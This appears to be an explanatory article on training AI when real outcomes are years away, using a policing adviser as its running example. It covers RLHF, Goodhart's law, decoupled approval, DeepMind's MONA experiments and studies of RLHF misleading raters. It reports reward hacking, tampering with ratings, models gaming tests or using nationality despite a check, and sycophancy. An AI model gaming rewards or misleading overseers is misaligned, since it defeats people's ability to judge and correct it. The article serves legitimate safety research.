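# Training AI on predicted or approved outcomes when real results take years

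## Why not train on the real results, and what can stand in for them?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. Each attempt gets a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works well when the score arrives quickly and accurately measures success, as in chess or a programming exercise with automatic tests. But in many jobs that people would like to hand to AI, the results take years to show, and even then people disagree about how to judge them. Examples include making a city safer through policing policy and helping someone live better through months of conversation. Researchers have therefore proposed training AI on a person's approval of an action, a forecast of where the action will lead, or a judgement of the reasoning behind it, all of which are available today.

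### How a reward shapes behaviour

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses the usual terms. An agent is a system that takes an action and receives an observation at each step. Its policy is the rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Reinforcement learning adds a numerical reward at each step and changes the policy to collect more of it, so the designer's intentions enter training only through the reward.

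*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics problem, and a program checked the final result of each. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25. The algorithm subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation (a measure of the scores' spread, here 0.43), so a right answer gets about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 score the same, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, because it learns by comparing attempts.

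No program can check whether a movement looks like a backflip, or whether an answer is kind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, handled such goals with a second network, the reward model. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The reward model learned to give each clip a score R that predicts those choices:

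P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the person prefers A, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The agent then trained against the reward model, which can score millions of attempts. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. The overseer is the person, group, or person with AI help whose judgement supplies the reward. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that AI companies now tune chatbots in the same two stages. They fit a reward model to people's rankings of answers, then train the chatbot to score well on it. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

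In the 2017 experiments, the reward model captured only part of the goal when the team collected comparisons only at the start of training. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

### What a ten-year reward would cost

Suppose an AI advises a city on where to send police patrols, whom to hire and which offences to pursue. The city will have recorded crime figures within a month, but it wants residents to be safe and to trust the police, and a fair test of that might take ten years.

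Even small training runs need many attempts. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) reports a run of six rounds of 384 attempts each, or 2,304 in all, for a model that plans a robot's actions. If each attempt were a decade of policing in one city, running them one after another would take 23,040 years. Running each round's attempts at the same time in 384 cities would still take 60 years, because each later round has to use the model that the previous round improved. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run was far larger, with 650 batches of 8,192 answers, or about 5.3 million graded answers. At ten years a batch, it would take 6,500 years and 8,192 cities.

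Another difficulty is that nobody can return a city to 2026 and try a different patrol plan. The robot model made six attempts at each task from the same starting state, and it learned only by comparing them. Adding more cities doesn't provide that kind of comparison, because any two cities differ in many ways besides the advice they took.

AI developers run into the delay problem even on tasks that take far less than ten years. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reproduce published research papers, which can take more than 12 hours. They judged it infeasible to train on complete attempts, so they cut attempts off at a time limit, which they lengthened in stages, and had another AI model grade the unfinished work against a checklist.

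Even if the wait did not matter, a single result at the end of a decade would give very little information about the thousands of decisions that led up to it. Leike and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem, as in working out which moves won a game of Go. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) analyses a simple version, in which an agent must solve several independent puzzles and earns a reward only if it gets all of them right. The useful signal shrinks exponentially as the number of puzzles grows. An agent that solves each puzzle 90% of the time earns the reward in 12% of runs with 20 puzzles, and in about one run in 38,000 with 100. Results in policing are less all-or-nothing, but they are still noisy, because a recession or a new drug can outweigh the effect of anything the adviser did.

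Old records of the many things cities have tried over past decades, and what followed, are a partial solution. The surrogate index, one of the substitutes below, depends on such records. But they cover only what cities did, and a good adviser would sometimes suggest something no city has tried.

### Late results and wrong measurements

A good enough forecast would close only one of the two gaps between the adviser's reward and what the city wants. It would address delay, since the real result comes late, but not definition, which is the problem that what gets measured is not what anyone wanted.

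*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, discusses the definition gap in the first of its two parts. Christiano lists pairs of goals in which the first is easy to measure and the second is hard, such as reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, or improving someone's reported satisfaction with life and helping them live well. He argues that trial and error already favours the measurable goal in each pair, and that machine learning will widen the difference by searching through far more strategies. He expects law enforcement to reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security, and eventually to create a false sense of security, hide failures and suppress complaints.

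Christiano's argument is about the future, and he grants that for a while people will notice bad measures and fix them. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, he added that he thought people would most likely avoid catastrophe, and that he was describing the most likely ways for them to fail. Carl Shulman replied that in-between outcomes looked unstable to him. In his view, people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and largely undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo it would go on to lose nearly all control. The two disagree about whether a half-repaired world could last, but neither disputes that the measures diverge from the goals.

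Crime figures show how far apart two measures of the same outcome can be, even before any AI is involved. The Presley Center (2026), a crime research centre at the University of California, Riverside, compared two American sources on rape and sexual assault. Between 2022 and 2023, the rate in police statistics fell from 0.45 to 0.40 incidents per 1,000 people. The estimate from the national victim survey, which asks people what has happened to them, rose from 0.40 to 0.78. Surveys of rare crimes are noisy, so the near-doubling may overstate the change. Still, an adviser rewarded for a lower police figure would have been rewarded in 2023 even though the survey estimate rose.

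A police department can also change its crime figures without changing how much crime occurs. The political scientist Laurel Eckhouse points out that American departments can reclassify a reported rape as "unfounded", meaning that no crime took place, which they cannot do with other violent crimes. She uses this difference to look for manipulation in the statistics. In her model of management by numbers, even officials who sincerely care about the public can end up doing work that is not in the public interest, because that is the work the numbers measure.

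People can also put less effort into work that nobody measures. The Becker Friedman Institute summarises a study by the economist Canice Prendergast in which arrests fell under one system of overseeing police officers and rose again after the force reversed it in late 2002. Prendergast calls the pattern "drive and wave", in which officers kept patrolling but engaged less. People usually report burglaries and assaults by calling the police, which leaves a record, so officers had more reason to respond to those crimes. Narcotics cases often depend on an officer choosing to look, and narcotics arrests fell.

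A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a true reward r* ranks outcomes as the designer would, but r* is too complex to write down, so the agent optimises an approximation r̂. Goodhart's law describes what tends to happen next, and is often worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the failure as using a metric to improve a system to the point where pushing further does no good or does harm. The metric may have been sensible at the start. For example, a city where recorded crime is falling is usually getting safer, provided nobody is manipulating the records.

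A flawless forecaster could read a proposed policy and predict exactly how many crimes the police would record in ten years, which would remove the delay. But suppose the adviser proposes closing half the front desks where people report crimes. The forecaster would correctly predict a large drop in recorded crime, because fewer people would report crimes, and the adviser would correctly receive a large reward. If anything, the forecaster's accuracy makes the problem worse, since a vaguer forecast might have missed the drop.

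A slow result can be easier to interpret than a fast one. Five-year survival after a cancer treatment leaves very little doubt about its meaning, while a customer's immediate star rating could mean many different things.

A second case, which has both gaps and a further complication, is an AI that helps a person work out what they value, such as whether to leave a career, what they owe their parents or how to vote. Christiano's essay has a version of this. An AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because Bob's vote is easy to observe, but it gets no such signal when helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that current chatbots already have this problem. In their account, the outcomes that matter for well-being are late and hard to observe, so training relies on measures such as engagement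 and whether the user liked the last reply, which produces chatbots that agree too much. They would rather measure regret, clarity and progress towards the person's goals, and psychologists have tested questionnaires for some of these. That would narrow the definition gap but may not close it, because the advice will have partly shaped the person who later fills in the questionnaire, and someone talked into shallow values may report no regret.

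### Which tasks have a usable signal

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where their training signal could come from. An algorithm can supply the signal for some tasks, and a person can supply it for others by demonstrating the task or judging attempts. The remaining tasks are "beyond human scale", meaning that no single person can do the task or take in enough of it to judge an attempt. The paper gives an example of each kind of task for each of two kinds of training.

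| | Algorithm supplies the signal | Person supplies the signal | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from correct examples | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

The policing adviser is in the same category as the transit system. For such tasks, they write, a person might be able to judge performance in the very long run, for instance by watching economic growth over several years, but learning from that feedback is very slow. People therefore usually use a short-term proxy that correlates with what they want. The paper's example is user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. An agent that optimizes hard for reported satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

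So developers will usually train on some substitute for the real result. If nobody designs one carefully, they will default to recorded crime because that data already exists.

### Three substitutes on one scale

In a 2022 essay, the non-profit research organisation Ought places the alternatives on a scale, using the example of an AI that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. At one end, developers train the adviser on the returns that its decisions earned, so that it favours whatever looks good in hindsight. This is outcome supervision, which the city cannot use for ten years. At the other end, the adviser imitates actions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor who has AI tools for checking them thoroughly. In between, the adviser imitates human choices, but when several options look about equally good, an opaque model that predicts long-term results picks among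 them.

**Approval** is an overseer's rating of an action before anyone has seen its consequences. Suppose the adviser proposes moving forty officers from traffic stops to foot patrols. A panel of residents, officers and a criminologist studies the plan and gives it 7 out of 10, which becomes the reward. The reward arrives in an afternoon instead of ten years. The panel can also consider trust, which no monthly statistic captures, so approval narrows the definition gap as far as the panel's understanding allows. Approval is at the supervisor's end of Ought's scale. A method called MONA combines such far-sighted ratings with training that ignores everything an action leads to later.

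A **forecast** replaces the panel's opinion with a prediction. A person, a betting market or a statistical model estimates how residents will answer a safety survey in ten years, and that estimate becomes the reward. The surrogate index is one such estimate, calculated from several early measurements. Ought's middle version also uses a forecast, but only to choose among options that a person already finds acceptable. An adviser rewarded solely on the forecast lacks that filter and is much nearer the outcome end of the spectrum.

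**Judging the reasoning**, or process supervision, rewards the steps of an argument. An evaluator checks whether the study the adviser relies on concerned a similar city, whether the staffing sums add up, and whether the conclusion follows. Ought favours this approach, partly because people can check short steps even when the whole task takes decades. It sits at the same end of the scale as approval, but the two can still disagree, because a sound plan with a sloppy justification could please the panel and fail the step-by-step check.

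Each substitute gives the system a reason to influence something different. This doesn't assume the system has motives, because training strengthens whatever behavior raised the reward. If the reward is for lower recorded crime, it can rise because there is less crime, but also because fewer victims report it or someone marks more cases as unfounded. A reward based on approval depends partly on the panel's impression of the plan, one based on a forecast depends on whatever the forecaster looks at, and one based on judged reasoning depends on how convincing each step appears. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training because of this risk. When it later used one for general helpfulness, it did so only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, having found that more could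 lead to reward hacking.

The question is hardest to answer well for the AI that helps someone work out their values, because the natural overseer is the person being advised, and much of the adviser's job is to change that person's mind.

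## How does training on human approval of actions work?

In 2014 Paul Christiano described an agent that estimates how its overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. He called this approval-directed behaviour. An approval-directed chess program would play the move its overseer would think best, while an ordinary chess program plays the move most likely to win, even if nobody can see why it works.

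All of the agent's foresight comes from the rating, as when the panel judged the foot-patrol plan with the next ten years in mind. Christiano thought this made the overseer's job more realistic, because comparing some actions is far easier than specifying a goal so exactly that a powerful system could safely pursue it in any situation. He also expected mistakes to do less damage. An overseer who skims the proposals gets a lazy adviser, but a slightly wrong goal may produce a system that works against its designer. However, the agent takes only actions that look good to both itself and the overseer, so the less able of the two limits how good its actions can be.

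Even when the overseer is wise, her ratings need to reflect how bad a mistake would be as well as which action is best. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows for certain whether it will. If she rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and the agent drives onto the bridge. If she would instead rate a fatal crossing at −1,000, the expected rating falls to 0.99 − 10, or about −9, and the agent doesn't cross.

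### Keeping an action from changing its own rating

A capable agent may find a way to interfere with ratings before they reach the training algorithm. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call this tampering in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Their example is an assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and gradually turns them into someone who gives high ratings.

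The function δ(s, a) gives the overseer's approval rating for action a in state s, the situation the agent is in. The ratings only have to put actions in the right order, so if the overseer prefers a₁ to a₂ in state s, then δ(s, a₁) is greater than δ(s, a₂). Because the rating already takes long-run consequences into account, the agent should maximise the current rating and ignore all later ones, which is called myopic optimisation.

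But the rating the agent receives may differ from δ. In their model, some actions lead to states in which a fixed amount gets added to every rating. Suppose the policing adviser can recommend publishing complaints data, which the panel honestly rates at 7, or signing a software contract, which it honestly rates at 2. The contract gives the adviser access to the system that stores the ratings, and that access adds 10 points to each of them. Under ordinary training, the adviser tries both, receives 7 and 12, and learns to recommend the contract.

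Decoupled approval separates the action taken from the action rated. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the overseer to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. The adviser would then receive these ratings:

| | Asks about complaints data | Asks about software contract |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out complaints data | 7 | 2 |
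| Carries out software contract | 17 | 12 |

Tampering raises both ratings equally, so publishing the data stays 5 points ahead whichever plan the city carries out, and training responds only to that difference. Uesato and colleagues prove more generally that, on average, each training update is the same as it would be with honest ratings. The proof relies on the action carried out being drawn independently of the action rated. The added points therefore don't push the policy in any particular direction, and their effect averages to zero.

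The method was also tested with neural networks in REALab, a simulated 3D environment built for studying tampering. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled agents avoided it and still did the task well. The simulated overseer gave accurate ratings but did not need to recognise tampering, which is an advantage because nobody can list every form of tampering beforehand.

The proof assumes that tampering raises all ratings by the same amount. If the contract let the adviser raise only the contract's own rating, the 5-point lead could disappear. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering violate this assumption. They also acknowledge that learning is impossible without any assumption about tampering, since an agent could overwrite every rating with the same number.

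A simpler protection is to get the rating before carrying out the action. Uesato and colleagues consider this impractical because a person would have to be on hand at every step, but it would be easy for a policing plan that changes once a month. Rating a plan first prevents it from influencing its own rating, but a plan the city carried out six months ago could still influence that rating.

### The MONA objective

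*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, studies plans that are rewarded later. The name is short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The paper divides reward hacking by the number of steps it needs. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user in a single reply. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps that earn a high reward only in combination. For example, the adviser might recommend new guidance in January that has officers record many assaults as "disorder", and then in June recommend a patrol plan that appears to work very well because recorded assaults have dropped.

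Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. This fails if nobody notices the hack, and a hack spread over several months is harder to notice. Its early steps can also damage the evidence people use to judge later steps. Farquhar and colleagues wanted a method that works even when the overseer can't recognise the hack.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for its own reward and for everything that follows:

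choose aₜ to maximise r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[ γ·r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ²·r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + … ]

Here t is the current step, sₜ is the state at that step, aₜ is the action and r is the reward. The sum in brackets runs to the end of the task. E is the average over the different ways events could go. The discount γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

MONA removes the bracket and adds a rating:

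choose aₜ to maximise rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ)

The immediate reward rᴵ measures what the action achieves right away. The approval reward rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Many actions in the middle of a task achieve nothing yet, so rᴵ is zero and the reward comes entirely from rᴬ.

In the January example, assume that nothing measurable changes that month and that γ is 1. The panel likes foot patrols. It sees no trick in the recording guidance, but not much point in it either. To make the comparison fair, ordinary training also uses the panel's rating.

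| January recommendation | Panel's rating | Later reward from recorded crime | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot patrols | 7 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| New recording guidance | 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 |

The guidance scores one point higher than the patrols under ordinary training, while the patrols score four points higher under MONA. To prevent the hack, the panel only had to find its first step less promising than an honest alternative, which is a much weaker requirement than detecting the hack. But if the panel had been persuaded that the guidance was a brilliant reform, MONA would have taught the adviser to recommend it.

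Training on human approval requires few changes to the usual training process. Farquhar and colleagues let their neural networks attempt the whole task, split each attempt into single steps, added the approval reward where the task's own reward did not already include it, and ran the usual training algorithm on the separate steps. The June plan still receives its June reward, but training credits none of that reward to what the AI did in January.

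Approval also must not depend on the action's observed results. When the team based ratings on what happened after the action, reward hacking returned even though the training was myopic.

Because training happens before anyone uses the system, the overseer can take a long time over each rating. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a rating could even involve a whole research project. But the number of ratings needed limits how long each one can take. A panel that rates one plan per working day would need about nine years for a small training run like the 2,304-attempt robot example, nearly as long as waiting for the real result. The city would need either many panels or a reward model fitted to one panel's ratings. With a reward model, most of the adviser's training would rest on predictions of approval.

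### What the theorem rules out

The developers support the method with Theorem 3.1, a result about incentives. The theorem uses a causal influence diagram, which has arrows from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has a control incentive over something if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training the action. This means the agent could score higher by controlling that thing.

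With ordinary training, the January recommendation affects the police department's state in January, which affects its state in each later month through June, and every month's reward counts. The agent therefore has a control incentive over every state and reward from January to June. With MONA, only the January rewards count towards the January action, so the agent has a control incentive over the current state, the immediate reward and the current approval, but not over later states or rewards.

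MONA changes which effects training reinforces without changing what causes what in the world. The recording guidance would still lower June's figures if the city adopted it, and a clever adviser might even be able to predict that.

The theorem leaves the incentive to influence the approval itself fully in place, for example by making a plan sound better than it is. It also doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a myopic agent could stumble on the first step of a hack because that step looks good for other reasons, and that habits from earlier training could lead a model to hack without any encouragement. They think such accidents are much less dangerous than actively searching for hacks, since long schemes that look good and turn out badly are hard to find by chance. That seems right for elaborate schemes but less certain for simple ones, such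 as changing how a department records crime, which takes only one memo.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues built three small tasks that allowed a multi-step hack, and trained agents on each with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA. Two of the tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had two steps. In those tasks, the two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could influence training on the first.

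In the test-driven development task, the model reads a programming problem in plain English, writes ten tests that a correct program should pass, and then writes the program. A second copy of Gemini scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. The reward for the program depends on how many of those tests it passes. The task represents jobs where people rely on an AI to help define success.

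With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that did little more than pass them. In a typical case, a problem asks for a program that counts something in a list, the test checks that an empty list gives zero, and the program always returns zero. These programs earned a high measured reward but did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had kept hidden. MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on the hidden tests. The pattern appeared in ten runs of each method. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because Gemini was already good at such problems. The researchers had to instruct it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

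In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025), the podcaster Daniel Filan questioned Lindner, one of MONA's developers, about this result. Filan argued that if the first step earns reward only for correct tests, trivial tests should score as well as thorough ones, so myopic training would not discourage them. Lindner agreed, although he expected the model's initial habits to favour better tests. He also thought the scoring model in the experiment probably gave some credit for thoroughness without being told to. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The result therefore supports the narrower claim that MONA works when the overseer slightly prefers the honest first step, even if it can't identify what is wrong with the other one.

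The loan task uses invented applications. The model first summarises an application, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. It is supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and another model penalises any summary that refers to it. The task is designed so that the model could score higher by using nationality, because the decision scored as right matches the applicant's finances 70% of the time and their nationality 100% of the time. With +1 for a match and −1 for a miss, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

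Agents with ordinary training scored above that ceiling and almost never received the penalty. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, these agents' scores fell sharply, showing that their decisions depended on nationality despite the check. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made almost no difference to their scores.

This task tested myopic training more than approval. The first step did not reward the model for writing a useful summary. Lindner told Filan that the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat every fact that seemed relevant. If the applications had been long and the summaries short, he would have expected worse decisions and would have added a rating for including the right information.

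Camera Dropbox, the third task, is a game on a 4×4 grid. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole in the corner. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole earns 1 point and each move loses 0.01, so the agent can score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The researchers based the approval reward on the score that a player who only ever delivers one box could expect from each position. Blocking the camera doesn't help that player, so the agent gains no approval for it.

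The main version calculated the best moves exactly, and the fully myopic agent did not block the camera. The team also ran a version with neural networks, and Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took these final rates from the data that DeepMind released:

| | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Delivers one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

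The contrast is as clean as possible, partly because the approval came from a player the researchers had already trained to do exactly what they wanted. The 91.5% cannot be an average over all three of the team's ordinary neural-network runs, because only two of them learned to hack. It describes how agents behave once they have learned to hack, and gives little indication of how often they learn to.

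A follow-up run tested another possible explanation, that MONA agents behave well only because they never come across the hack. The run started from a network that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it takes to learn the intended behaviour from scratch.

### How far ahead to look

Training can fall anywhere between full myopia and ordinary training. M-step myopia trains each action on the immediate rewards from M steps, starting with the current one, and relies on approval to account for everything later. MONA is the case where M = 1. Camera Dropbox lasts at most 50 moves, so M = 50 is ordinary training there.

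Raising M in the game usually made agents more competent, until they could look far enough ahead to see that blocking the camera would earn more reward. They then started to hack, first from starting positions where the hack takes few moves and eventually from all of them. In a variant where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, the hacks were harder, so agents could have longer horizons before they started hacking. This helps in choosing a horizon for the game because the researchers wrote the hack themselves, but a city does not know how many months its adviser's easiest trick would take, so it would have to choose a cautious horizon.

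The researchers also tested a less reliable overseer by adding random errors to the approval rewards. A horizon of M = 1 was enough with perfect approval, but with noisy approval the agent needed a longer one to make up for the errors. This narrowed the range of safe and competent horizons but did not eliminate it. Lindner told Filan that the range was something like 5 to 15 moves, and that noise had done much less harm than he expected. But when the typical error was 0.9, almost the value of a box, agents trained without approval avoided hacking better, although they needed a longer horizon to manage the task.

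Random errors are probably the easiest kind to handle, as Lindner acknowledged. They push in every direction, so they seldom favour the particular steps that prepare a hack. But people's errors have patterns. A panel that always overrates plans with impressive charts would push the adviser the same way every time, and the experiment doesn't cover errors of that kind.

Looking further ahead does not always help, either. In one of the paper's theoretical examples, an agent chooses between an upper path with successive rewards of +1, −10 and +100 and a lower path with rewards of −1, +10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with +9, takes the lower path and ends with −91. An agent that looks all three steps ahead takes the upper path again. Because of examples like this, the team could not prove any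 simple rule about how safety or performance changes with M.

Developers also have to decide what counts as one step. In a chatbot it could be a single reply, and for the policing adviser it could be one monthly recommendation. If the adviser instead submitted a ten-year strategy as one action, MONA would offer no protection within that action, and the panel itself would have to find every problem in the document. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. Lindner describes a research agent that would normally work for a day before anyone judged the result. A developer could instead stop it after an hour and ask whether its approach is good.

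### What approval costs, and who uses it

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only a single step. In the programming task, a model could write thorough tests and then a program that lists the expected answer to each one. This hack needs no preparation. It sometimes happened, and the team discouraged it with a separate penalty for long programs. They argue that single-step hacks are generally easier to catch, because the agent has fewer ways to deceive in one step than in ten. They call this argument pragmatic, and it depends on the size of the step.

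The other drawback is reduced capability. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game baffled experts, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible, because an overseer would not have approved of it in advance. If the policing adviser found a strange but excellent way to reduce violence, a sceptical panel would reject it along with the strange and harmful ones, and the adviser would be trained not to suggest it.

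Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks Move 37 is a poor example of what training on human approval could lose. Lee thought hard when he saw the move, and the commentators found it unusual but seemed to understand it fairly quickly. Filan thinks AI's discoveries about opening play are a better example, because some of those moves look wrong to a person until they have followed the game about ten moves further. He suggested measuring the loss by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur.

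There is reason to expect the agent to surpass the amateur by some margin. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval of an action equals the reward an expert could expect after taking over from that point, an ideally trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. At each step, the agent picks the action the expert would rate highest, even if the expert would not have thought of it. Lindner compared this to supervising students, because he can recognise excellent research proposals that he could not have come up with himself.

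The performance lost by restricting an agent's strategy matters less when the alternative reward is flawed. In Go, the reward is for winning, which is exactly what the designers want, so a restriction can only make the agent lose more games. In the programming task, the measured reward was flawed, and MONA agents did better on the tests that mattered. Recorded crime is also a flawed measure, so it is much more like the programming task than like Go.

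In 2025 MONA's developers advised against using it to train current systems. They judged that the harm from reward hacking was still limited, and that companies could monitor for it and correct it. They made an exception for cases where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. They expected the general advice to change as systems became able to hack in ways people could not detect or fix in time.

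One developer also normally puts "significant effort" into preventing and detecting hacks. To see what might happen without that effort, it trained a model of the Opus class, Anthropic's name for its larger models, on many real training tasks that could be hacked. The model learned to hack, and the developer writes in a post about the run, *training a misaligned reward seeker*, that the industry "lacks a general solution" to the problem.

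RLHF is the closest relative of MONA in wide use. Lindner called it "kind of MONA already", because developers usually train a chatbot to earn approval for one reply at a time. An agent that works through a long task in many steps is a harder test. Lindner said in June 2025 that the team had hoped to produce realistic demonstrations with such agents but had not managed to, because the language models available when they began were too weak for the training to work. He expected it to be much easier by the time he spoke.

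## Can approved actions merely look good?

Under MONA, the reward for each action still depends on the overseer's judgment of it, so approval can favour good actions over those that merely look good only to the extent that the overseer can tell the difference.

### What the overseer has to know

In the Arbital essay *Abstract approval-direction*, Paul Christiano imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To reward the right choice, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given the AI's evidence and time to think. Christiano concludes that to guide the AI's action well enough, she needs to know everything it knows, "and nothing more".

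An overseer needs to know much less to judge an action than to judge a whole future, but she still needs to know a lot. Suppose a diamond is in one of two boxes. The AI's evidence makes box B 90% likely to hold it, while the overseer's more limited evidence makes box A 60% likely. She approves of choosing A, so training makes the AI choose A, and it finds the diamond 10% of the time instead of 90%. If the AI can explain its choice before she rates it, it can raise its rating by showing her the evidence for B, or by saying whatever makes people confident in the box it picked. If she can't check the explanation, training won't favour an honest explanation over one that is merely persuasive.

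The policing panel is in this position whenever the adviser has read twenty years of incident reports and the panel has read only a summary. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an extreme version. A model predicts what cameras will show, and a planning algorithm picks actions whose predicted pictures look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they falsely show happy faces. The model internally represents the fact that the pictures are false, but the people judging the plan see only the pictures.

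Christiano thought overseers could often know enough to judge an AI's decisions, since they can spend days evaluating a decision that took the AI seconds, or leave the evaluation to people they trust. In another essay on Arbital, he added that even a rough model of what people want would include asking them and not manipulating them, so small errors would get corrected. Ryan Carey replied in the comments that this may hold for the kinds of action people normally take, but an agent that searches hard for the highest-rated action could choose one far outside that range, where nobody has tested the ratings.

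### What training on ratings has taught

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on ratings makes a model more accurate or just more convincing. They trained small language models for two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote programs. The team then paid people to judge the output, allowing 3 minutes for an answer and 10 for a program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although accuracy barely changed. The raters also accepted many more of the wrong outputs:

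| Task, and what supplied the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained story models invented statistics that sounded authoritative. They also stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument, which had made wrong answers easy to spot. The programming model wrote tangled code, so raters gave up reading it and ran a few simple tests of their own. One program passed all of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't being lazy.

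This study became a standard reference, but its set-up has serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the stories were cut off after a few hundred words. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all. When Chandna and colleagues gave the whole story to both the reward model and the model being trained, and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Wen's team told them that the information was limited deliberately, because real raters also have limited information.

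Given this criticism, Wen and colleagues' results are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to avoid such a handicap. But the faulty experiment reasonably illustrates what happens when the knowledge condition fails. Neither the model nor its judge could identify the right answer, so training could improve only the model's arguments. Having a panel rate a ten-year policing plan may resemble the faulty experiment more than the repaired one.

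More recent evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases it. In their idealised model, training changes the probability of each reply y like this:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β·r(y))

Here r is the reward, and β sets how strongly training favors higher reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees 30% of the time. If the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction, agreement rises to 54% when β is 1 and to 76% when β is 2. If it scores correction one point higher, agreement falls to 14% when β is 1. Whether RLHF makes a model more or less sycophantic therefore depends on bias in the comparisons people made, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, also stresses.

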